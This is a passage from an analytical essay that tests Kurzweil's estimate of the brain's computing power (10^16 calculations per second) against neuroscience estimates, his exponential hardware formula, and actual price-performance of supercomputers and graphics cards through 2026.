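The strongest case that 10^16 is far too low comes from research on single neurons. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, fibres that branch out from the cell body. Signals that arrive close together on the same branch can amplify one another, so the branch does some processing before anything reaches the cell body. Simple models leave this out and treat the neuron as adding up its signals and firing when the total passes a threshold.

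In work first released in 2019, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity by asking how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from the fifth layer of the cortex, and trained networks to predict its behaviour to the millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the firing very accurately and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The researchers suggested that NMDA receptors, which respond to signals unusually slowly, may make the neuron much harder to imitate.

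Carlsmith calculated that running such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s (10^10 per neuron), which is 100,000 times Kurzweil's figure.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, which adds up inputs and fires at a threshold | 5,000 to 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Kurzweil's 10^16, divided equally | 10^5 | 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane | About 10^6 | About 10^17 |
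| Deep network of Beniaguev, Segev and London | About 10^10 | About 10^21 |

Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for a neuron model that needs more computation than one of the two classic models and less than the other. It would not be enough for the deep network, but there are reasons to doubt that a brain simulation would need it. The network shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to imitate the cell, but a more efficient program might need less. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) had more success with a simple approach when they imitated a detailed model of a neuron from a shallower layer of the cortex, using inputs like those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy by adding the inputs together and applying a single non-linear step.

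The two groups studied different cells with different inputs, so their results do not contradict each other. Both imitated computer models of neurons, whose accuracy is uncertain. Neuroscientists cannot yet record all the signals that reach a living neuron, so they cannot test which simplification preserves what the neuron does for the brain.

Another estimate in Carlsmith's survey, also about 10^21 FLOP/s, accounts for computation in dendrites by treating each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of program that slides small filters over its input. Here the filters represent the branches of the dendrites and several moments in time. The estimate is calculated from the sizes of these filters and the numbers of neurons and connections.

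Almost all of that total comes from the cerebellum, which contains the Purkinje cells, very large neurons with around 100,000 synapses each. Simulators can calculate how charge spreads through a neuron with much less computation than convolution requires, so the total depends heavily on the choice of convolution. Only a small part of the total comes from the cortex, so even if it were right, it would not show that language and reasoning need anything like 10^21 FLOP/s.

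Physics gives a further reason to doubt estimates as high as 10^21 operations per second. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 10^21 simple operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If the brain's work required that many, the brain would have to be close to ideally efficient, but Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy.

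This is not a strict ceiling, because the brain does not do ordinary computer arithmetic, and a computer might need many operations to imitate something that brain tissue does with little energy. Still, several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

### Whether reproducing the function is enough

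Kurzweil answers arguments from biological complexity by pointing to the artificial pancreas, which regulates blood sugar without imitating the organ's cells. The comparison works where engineers know what the replacement must do. Physicians can state the right insulin dose for a given blood sugar level, but nobody can give an equivalent specification for most circuits in the brain. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that researchers have to know what a circuit is doing before they can tell which of its details matter, and that they don't know this for most of the brain.

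The nematode worm *C. elegans* illustrates the difficulty. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes models that reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but still treats how much biological detail is needed as an open question.

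Without an agreed specification, some experts start with a simple model that has worked and want evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence that a simpler model leaves out nothing important. Neither side can currently provide the evidence the other wants, so their estimates differ greatly even when they accept the same facts.

Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. No single number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge, but it may be possible to show that 100,000 would be enough. This framing favours Kurzweil, because his forecast requires only that 10^16 calculations per second be enough for the right program to do what the brain does, even if a better program could run on fewer.

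Evidence for low estimates also comes from AI systems that perform tasks the brain is good at. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, compared systems for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he found that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's capacity by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* therefore lists his estimate of the brain's "basic functional capacity" as below 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Kurzweil's figure.

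Drexler used Kurzweil's method with better examples, because these systems perform tasks that involve the cortex. The method still has the same weakness, which is that someone must decide what fraction of the brain a narrow task occupies. Carlsmith made a similar estimate from vision and stated his guesses explicitly. His middle version is as follows.

1. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, needs about 10^9 operations for each picture. People can recognize about ten images per second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s.
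2. The network makes mistakes that people do not make, so he allows a hundred times as much computation for human-level performance, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
3. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If sorting pictures takes 1 percent of its capacity, the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain.
4. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith described his numbers for the second and third steps as "very made-up". With other numbers, he got results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Kurzweil's 10^16 falls within this range, but so would a figure a hundred times lower.

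Some researchers have estimated the brain's computing speed from how much information it moves around, but they have not found a narrower answer. AI Impacts treated each signal through a synapse as one step across a network and found that eight supercomputers had similar ratios of arithmetic to such steps. Applying this ratio to the brain gives between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison between communication in the brain and in a single graphics processor, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Both estimates rely on the assumption that evolution balanced computation and communication roughly as hardware designers do.

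### Where the figure sits in later reviews

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside a brain, so it is closer to Kurzweil's uploading than to his functional simulation. Their estimates of the computing power needed depend on the level of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for modelling groups of neurons to 10^43 for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at their workshop, participants favoured levels between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and the cell's chemical reactions, at 10^25.

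These figures are rough, even compared with other estimates in the field. Carlsmith noticed that the 10^18 figure seems inconsistent with the method used in the rest of the roadmap's table, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 steps per second). The workshop's participants also had a particular interest in emulation.

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method, which is much closer to Kurzweil's question. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. On his view, Kurzweil's figure, which is ten times higher, is even more likely to be enough. He emphasized that the experts had reached no consensus, and he thought his choice of interviewees might have favoured low estimates.

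Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range, and much of it builds on Carlsmith's number:

- *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, begins with his 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. Its central value of 10^24 operations per year equals about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a hundredfold in either direction.
- *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s directly from Carlsmith as its benchmark for a human brain.
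- *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses Kurzweil's value, 10^16 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, but treats it as a convenient unit and makes no claim that such a computer could reproduce a mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher figures of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s by another. The first method has the same fault as Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, because it uses a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second for every neuron. Using average firing rates would lower the first range by a factor of at least 1,000.

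Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the hardware needed for emulation and called the requirements "radically uncertain". They calculated the computing power needed for two simplified types of brain model and found that a human-scale version would need a large cluster of processors. Neither type included the long-term changes at synapses that let a brain form new memories, so even the more complex one would lack something essential to human intelligence.

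| Source | What the computer must do | Speed (FLOP/s unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2005) | Reproduce the brain's functions | 10^16 cps |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulate the brain at the levels of detail their workshop favoured | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Perform the brain's tasks by any means | 10^13 to 10^17 plausible; 10^15 more likely than not enough; under 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 |
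| *GATE* (2025) | Perform the tasks that are hardest to automate | About 3 × 10^16, give or take a factor of 100 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) | Serve as a reference unit | 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17 |

### The memory figure

Kurzweil estimates that everything a person knows amounts to 10^13 bits. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of how much people retain from words, pictures and other material to estimate that they add about two bits per second to long-term memory. That amounts to roughly 10^9 bits over a lifetime, or one ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

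Some of that gap exists because the two men counted different things. Landauer measured information that people could show they remembered. His tests would miss much of what it takes to ride a bicycle or recognize a voice, and a working machine might need to store its knowledge less compactly. But these differences would have to explain a factor of 10,000, and Kurzweil's figure of a million bits per chunk is not based on any experiment. Landauer's result is good evidence that 10^13 bits would be more than enough for the facts and experiences a person can recall.

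Measurements of synapses lead to much larger totals. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 levels of strength. Other researchers cited by Carlsmith give values from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits, which is 50 to 500 times Kurzweil's functional estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a slightly higher total, 10^15 bytes, though it describes the measurement as 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse instead of 4.7 bits.

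Kurzweil's lower figure could still be enough for a functional simulation, because much of the storage capacity of synapses may not hold useful knowledge. The brain may store the same thing in many places, and many synapses may help to run the body or process sights and sounds without recording anything a person would call a memory.

His estimate for a detailed copy is harder to defend. It assumes 10^4 bits for each connection, about 2,000 times the minimum that Bartol and colleagues found. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Kurzweil also wanted to record which neurons each connection joins. Fiala (2007) included that information and needed only 128 bits per synapse, with 120 to identify the synapse and the neurons on either side and 8 for its state. At that rate, 10^14 connections require about 1.3 × 10^16 bits, roughly one eightieth of Kurzweil's 10^18. The remaining bits would have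 to describe chemical details whose importance nobody has established.

Memory can limit a simulation even when the processors are fast enough. Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his large brain simulation. He did not have that much, so his program had to reconstruct the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does. A computer with 10^16 cps could therefore be inadequate if it had only Kurzweil's 10^13 bits of memory and the right program turned out to work synapse by synapse.

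### The defensible range

For a machine that only has to do what the brain does, defensible estimates range from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of ten thousand. Kurzweil's 10^16 is a tenth of the upper end and ten times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. The true requirement could be below this range, because evolution had to build the brain from slow, noisy cells and could not start again with a better design. It could also be above it, perhaps as high as 10^21, if the processing inside individual neurons turns out to be essential and hard to simplify.

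Estimates of the brain's memory capacity vary even more, from about 10^9 bits for what people demonstrably remember to about 10^16 bits for a record of every synapse.

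## How did exponential hardware curves turn the figure into a date?

Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought over the twentieth century, fitted a formula to the points, and extended it until it reached 10^16 calculations per second, in 2023. That date depends heavily on his belief that the doubling time of computing keeps getting shorter. A curve with the same values in 1900 and 2000 but a constant doubling time would not reach 10^16 until about 2046.

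### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil explains the shrinking doubling time by the feedback loop in his law of accelerating returns, in which people use computers to design better ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he writes the loop as equations with three variables. V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He begins with two assumptions:

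- V = c1 × W. Computing speed is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c2 × V. The rate at which knowledge grows, dW/dt, is proportional to computing speed.

Here c1 and c2 are constants. Together the assumptions give dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W, so knowledge grows in proportion to its current amount. It therefore grows exponentially, as W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t), where W0 is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. Computing speed grows at the same rate, so its doubling time is constant.

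A constant doubling time does not match Kurzweil's data, in which it falls from three years to one. He therefore adds N, the resources that the world devotes to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too: N = c3 × e^(c4 × t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both speed and resources, so dW/dt = c2 × N × V. The solution is:

W = W0 × exp[(c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t)]

where exp[x] means e to the power x. The exponent is itself growing exponentially, which makes this a double exponential.

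Kurzweil considers it conservative to make speed proportional to knowledge, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double a computer's speed, together they make it four times as fast. But his equations have no term for improvements becoming harder to find. If each doubling took more research than the one before, c2 would fall over time, and growth could slow even while spending rose.

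He also considers stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Knowledge would then become infinite at a definite moment, a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite. In another version, he replaces growing resources with a network effect, assuming that a network of n users has a value proportional to n × log(n), and again gets a double exponential. Since two different mechanisms produce the same type of curve, a good fit to historical data cannot show which of them is at work, if either is.

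### The formula

For the data, Kurzweil used 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes plotting their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, on a chart where every step up the vertical axis multiplies the speed by the same factor. Ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart. His points curved upwards. The formula he fitted to them appears in both the essay and the 2005 appendix:

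S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The year 2023 is 123 years after 1900, and 123/100 is 1.23.
2. 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505.
3. Multiplying by 6.00 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11.00 leaves 16.03.
4. S is therefore 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16 cps.

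| Year | cps for $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 (one calculation every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 months |

The appendix projects that the price of enough computing to match one brain will fall to one cent around 2037, which agrees with the last row, since $1,000 is 100,000 cents. In 2001, Kurzweil used the same formula to give 2023 as the date for 2 × 10^16 cps. He halved his estimate for the brain in 2005 but kept the year, because at that point on the curve a factor of two moves the date by only eleven months.

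The three constants set the curve's values in 1900 and 2000 and how much it bends between them. A straight line on Kurzweil's chart with the same end points would rise by 14.4 powers of ten in a century, doubling every 2.1 years. At that pace, it would reach 10^16 in about 2046. Kurzweil's curve reaches it 23 years earlier because it bends upward.

The formula has the same shape as the double exponential in Kurzweil's model, and the model would produce it if N grew by about 1.2 percent a year (the natural logarithm of 3.4, divided by 100). Kurzweil's own figures show much faster growth. He reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue rose by 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002. If N had grown at that rate, the doubling time in the model would have halved about every four years, whereas in the formula it halves every 57 years. Revenue is only one possible measure of N, but the mismatch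 is large. The model illustrates how a double exponential could arise, but the formula's fit is not evidence that computing works that way.

The formula also gives higher speeds than Kurzweil reports elsewhere in the book. He writes that $1,000 first bought one MIPS in 1990 and that it bought about 2,000 MIPS at the time of writing. The formula gives 11 MIPS for 1990 and about 26,000 MIPS for 2004. Kurzweil remarks in the 2001 essay that the figures for 2000 and later assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones. This may explain part of the gap in 2004, but not the gap in 1990. If the speed that $1,000 buys grew from 2,000 MIPS in 2004 at the formula's rate, it would reach 10^16 cps in about 2026.

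### 2020, 2023 and 2025

The 2005 book gives three dates for 10^16 cps at $1,000, each on different assumptions.

- **2025** is the date that Kurzweil reads from his chart of projected computing growth in chapter 3. It assumes ordinary, general-purpose processors, and he starts from personal computers that then ran at a little over 10^9 cps.
- **2023** is the date in the appendix, which comes from the formula. Kurzweil does not explain why it is two years earlier than the date from the chart.
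- **About 2020** is the date he uses most often. It assumes that people find cheaper ways to get the computation than buying a general-purpose processor.

He describes two such ways. One is to use application-specific integrated circuits, chips designed for a single type of calculation. Video games already used them to draw moving images, and Kurzweil expected a brain simulation to involve plenty of repetitive work that would suit them. He estimated they could improve price-performance a thousandfold and so bring the 2025 date forward by about eight years. The other is to borrow computers over the Internet. He estimated that at least 99 percent of their capacity was unused, and that using it could add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

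Together, these shortcuts could multiply price-performance by as much as a million. By Kurzweil's own reckoning, that gain would bring the date forward by about fifteen years, but he moves it by only five. Under his formula, five years at that stage corresponds to about a 40-fold gain, which special-purpose chips could provide without the Internet if he was right about them.

The factor for borrowed computers is doubtful. Kurzweil's curve already counts the full speed of a $1,000 machine, whether or not its owner uses it. If 99 percent of capacity lies idle, using it all would let people do a hundred times as much computing as they do now, but it would not add to the capacity the curve counts. One person can borrow thousands of machines that others have paid for, but all users together cannot get more computing than they have bought.

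A lower estimate of the brain's speed also gives a date of 2020. In chapter 2, Kurzweil writes that personal computers will match the brain by around 2020, or possibly sooner, depending on how conservative the estimate is. His regional estimates were 10^14 and 10^15 cps, and the formula puts computers at those speeds in about 2017 and 2020.

Kurzweil projected from the semiconductor industry's published road map that $1,000 would buy 10^13 bits of working memory by around 2018, so memory did not delay any of these dates.

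### Does an error in the brain estimate matter?

Kurzweil argues that the date of the Singularity does not depend on an exact figure for the brain. If his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he writes, the delay would be only about eight years. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one.

Kurzweil reasons in a note that a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. Because the doubling time is slowly shrinking, he reduces this to eight years. Each further thousandfold increase then takes a little less time than the one before.

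The table compares his figures with the formula, counted from 2023, and with constant doubling times.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Delay by the formula, from 2023 | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 8.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 years | 16.4 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 years | 23.5 years | 30 years | 60 years |

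The formula's delays are slightly longer than Kurzweil's because they start from 2023. He was describing a delay to the Singularity, which comes later on the curve, when doublings are faster.

Kurzweil is right that exponential growth reduces the effect of large errors in the brain estimate. But at two years per doubling, a thousandfold error still moves the date by two decades, which is longer than the gap between his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. His claim holds only if his growth curve is right, and an error in the curve shifts the date for every estimate of the brain.

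If $1,000 bought 2,000 MIPS in 2004, as Kurzweil writes, reaching 10^16 cps for the same price takes a little over 22 doublings. That would happen in 2026 if each doubling took one year, and in 2048 if each took two. On Kurzweil's formula, the brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred million to cause the same 22-year delay. He defended his forecast against errors in the brain estimate, which threaten it less than errors in the doubling time.

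### How fast was computing really improving?

The case for a doubling time of about one year begins with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Moore first put the interval at one year and later at two. Kurzweil argues that counting transistors understates progress because smaller transistors also switch faster. By his figures, the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, while the cost of one transistor switching once, which takes speed into account, halved every 1.1 years. He adds that better processor designs improved performance further.

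Faster switching accounted for nearly a third of the rate of improvement behind that 1.1-year halving time. If transistors kept getting cheaper but stopped getting faster, the halving time would rise to 1.6 years, unless better designs made up the difference.

Kurzweil gets a slower rate by comparing two computers he had used. As a student in 1967, he had access to an IBM 7094, which ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost millions of dollars. His personal computer of 2004 was 8,000 times as fast and cost about a thousandth as much. He calculates that cost per MIPS improved by a factor of about eight million, which he counts as 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. (Eight million is closer to 23 doublings, or one every 19 months.) He argues that the newer machine's much larger memory, better instructions and better software would shorten the doubling time further. Those improvements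 are real but don't belong in a forecast of when $1,000 will buy a given number of calculations per second.

Others thought the record showed even slower growth. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi reviewed the many versions of the law and argued that people had stretched it far beyond Moore's original assumptions, from the costs of making chips to processor performance and even social development. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's work, noted that the data for any version tend to show a doubling time longer than the familiar eighteen months, perhaps close to three years. He thought the difference was very significant for long-term predictions such as Kurzweil's. The difference is significant, but a doubling time for transistors or chip prices is not directly comparable with one for speed per dollar, which combines several improvements.

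William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built an independent series that is closer to what Kurzweil was trying to measure. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated the cost of a standard amount of computation from the nineteenth century onwards, beginning with people calculating by hand. He found that performance for a given cost had improved by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900. From 1940 to 2001, it grew by an average of 55 percent a year, doubling about every nineteen months.

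Nordhaus and Kurzweil largely agree about the period from 1940 to 2001, for which Kurzweil's formula gives average growth of 51 percent a year. They disagree about earlier years. Nordhaus found a gain of only perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, then a sharp acceleration around the time of the war. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing became about 6,000 times cheaper between 1900 and 1940 alone.

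Kurzweil takes the bend in his curve as evidence of a law that has operated since 1900. But a long period of slow growth followed by a much faster one would also look like an upward bend when plotted over a century. A single break, caused by the arrival of electronic computers, gives no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Nordhaus's average is consistent with some acceleration after 1940, since an average over six decades can hide a faster rate at the end. Moravec's chart, which Kurzweil reproduces, also shows the slope increasing over time, though it includes many of the same machines.

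The following table shows what each doubling time would mean for the date, starting from 2,000 MIPS per $1,000 in 2004.

| Doubling time | Basis | $1,000 buys 10^16 cps in about |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking from 14 months | Kurzweil's formula | 2026 |
| 18.5 months | Kurzweil's own two computers | 2038 |
| 19 months | Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001 | 2039 |
| 2 years | Moore's later estimate, for transistors per chip | 2048 |
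| 3 years | Kling's reading of Tuomi | 2071 |

Some critics thought the problem went beyond computers. In *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, an online reviewer broadly sympathetic to the book accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking technologies that fit his law. Commenters offered counterexamples such as nuclear power, drug discovery and construction costs, and one pointed out that the speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976. These examples count against a general law of accelerating returns in technology, but much less against the date for 10^16 cps, which needs only the trend in computing to continue. Some commenters also brought up the slowing growth of processor clock speeds. Another replied that newer chips were outperforming those of about 2005 at lower clock speeds, and that Kurzweil's measure was computing power per dollar.

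### Exponentials and S-curves

Even a correct measurement of past growth does not show how long that growth will last. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, raised this objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). Kurzweil had used Modis's collection of milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence of acceleration. Modis argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off near a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a trend that fits an exponential very well may still be about to flatten.

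Data from early in an S-curve may show little sign of the ceiling. In the standard equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If computing had faced a ceiling of 10^12 cps per $1,000, the 2 × 10^9 cps of 2004 would have been 0.2 percent of it, and the growth rate would have been only 0.2 percent below its maximum. Nobody could have detected so small a difference among 49 scattered points. Yet at that ceiling, $1,000 of computing would have reached only one ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

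The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objected that exponential growth of this kind cannot be sustained in practice. He cited Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, with the next doubling after fourteen years and another seven years after that. Bess argued that this soon leads to absurdity if followed literally. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on), by which point progress would be infinite. The objection is valid for that description of progress in general, but not for the hardware formula, in which the doubling time takes more than half a century to halve.

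Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies follow S-curves, and he built this into his theory. He calls each method of building computers, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, a "paradigm". Each paradigm improves exponentially until it nears its limits. Research money then moves to alternatives, and one of them takes over, so a series of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. By his count, computing had already passed through five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The successor is usually in use in some small market before the old paradigm reaches its limits. Transistors, for example, were already common in portable radios around 1960, when engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes much smaller.

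Exponential growth can hit a ceiling, as when a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, multiplies until it runs out of food and space. Kurzweil argues that technology does not depend on a fixed stock of this kind, because each generation of tools makes the next easier to build. He accepts that physics limits computing but thinks the limit is very far away. He calculates that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 cps without producing much heat, and he projects that $1,000 will not buy that much computing until 2080.

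The four successful handovers are evidence that engineers find replacements, and a good answer to anyone who claims that the end of one type of chip must mean the end of progress. But four is a small number of cases, and Kurzweil needed the next handover to happen on time. In 2001, he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019. His formula gives about 5.5 × 10^14 cps for $1,000 in that year, so the last factor of eighteen before 10^16 would have to come from whatever replaced those chips.

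Kurzweil expected the replacement to be three-dimensional molecular computing, with carbon nanotube circuits as a leading possibility. By 2005, researchers had built single transistors and memory cells of this kind in laboratories, but nobody was selling computers made from them, so there was no record of falling prices. From about 2019, the curve depends on a technology with no price history improving at least as fast as the one it replaced.

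## Did hardware reach 10^16 when he said it would?

Supercomputers passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, about when Kurzweil had forecast. But $1,000 still did not buy that speed in 2026, after his forecast dates of 2020, 2023 and 2025 had passed. At list prices, it bought about 5 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14 of the much less precise 8-bit operations that many AI programs use. Working memory also fell short of his 2018 forecast by a factor of about ten. Kurzweil has since cut his estimate for the brain to about 10^14 calculations per second, which $1,000 can buy if low-precision operations count.

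### Supercomputers

The first machine to pass 10 petaFLOP/s was the K computer, which Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN built in Kobe, Japan. In November 2011 it ran at 10.5 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, the test behind the official supercomputer ranking. Linpack measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. A year earlier the record was 2.6 petaFLOP/s, so Kurzweil's "around 2010" was slightly too early, and his "early in the 2010s" was right.

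In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil wrote that a supercomputer had matched some of the more conservative estimates of the speed needed to simulate the brain's function. On the *About The Author* page of the book's website, he gave the same speed for a newer machine, IBM's Sequoia.

This forecast has the clearest outcome of any he made about hardware. Linpack measures the speed a machine achieves in practice, and the K computer reached 93 percent of its theoretical maximum in the most demanding of the common number formats. But the result is little evidence about price, because a government that wants a faster supercomputer can buy a bigger one. The K computer cost more than a billion dollars, and each $1,000 of that bought roughly 10^10 cps, the speed Kurzweil gave in 2012 for a routine desktop computer.

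### What $1,000 buys

The fairest test of the second forecast uses graphics processors. Kurzweil based his 2020 date on these video-game chips, and they now do most of the world's AI computing. For some gaming cards from Nvidia, the largest maker, the table shows the peak speed Nvidia published divided by the launch price.

| Card | Launch price | 32-bit operations per second for $1,000 | 8-bit operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula for that year |
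|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | $599 | 5.8 × 10^11 | – | 9 × 10^10 |
| GTX 680 (2012) | $499 | 6.2 × 10^12 | – | 4 × 10^12 |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | $699 | 4.3 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^15 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 |

In 2006 a graphics card gave about six times the speed per dollar that Kurzweil's formula called for, and in 2012 cards were still slightly ahead. By 2020 they gave only 1/27 of the required speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, or about a third if 8-bit operations count. Between 2020 and 2025 the speed per dollar required by the formula rose more than fortyfold, while the cards' 8-bit speed per dollar rose by about a quarter.

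The formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17 cps for 2026. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 falls short of that by a factor of about 260 in 8-bit arithmetic and about 2,100 in 32-bit arithmetic. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil gave a slower schedule in the main text of his 2005 book, where he wrote that $1,000 would buy 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, several years later than his formula predicts. That schedule implies a little over 10^16 cps for 2026, which is still about 25 times what the card delivers for the same money in 8-bit arithmetic.

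The table favours Kurzweil by counting only the price of the graphics card, which is just part of a computer, and by using launch prices and peak speeds. Shops have often charged far more than the launch price, and programs rarely sustain a chip's peak speed. But the table also works against him by ignoring inflation. He defined his $1,000 in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2005 had about the buying power of $1,700 in 2026. Adjusting for inflation improves the recent results by less than a factor of two.

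Other chips from the same period do no better. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares hardware on sale in about 2023 and finds between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Its figures mix number formats, so they are useful only for the order of magnitude. For instance, the 8-bit speed it lists for the RTX 4090 is actually the card's 32-bit speed, and the highest value, for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, is a peak reached only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

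Even the newest data-centre hardware probably doesn't provide 10^16 operations per second for $1,000. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10^16 operations per second) for its Rubin chip in 4-bit arithmetic, so the chip would have to sell for $5,000 or less to meet that target. Nvidia's previous data-centre chips have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Why the number format matters

A computer can store a number in more or fewer bits. A 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, while 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values and 4 bits only 16. Numbers with fewer bits need much smaller multiplying circuits, so a designer can fit more circuits on a chip. They also reduce the amount of data the chip has to move. Trained neural networks tolerate the rounding well, which is why chipmakers have added progressively shorter formats.

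For a single card, the RTX 5090, the choice of format moves the answer by more than three orders of magnitude:

| Format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, as in the K computer's test | 8 × 10^11 | 12,000-fold |
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 190-fold |
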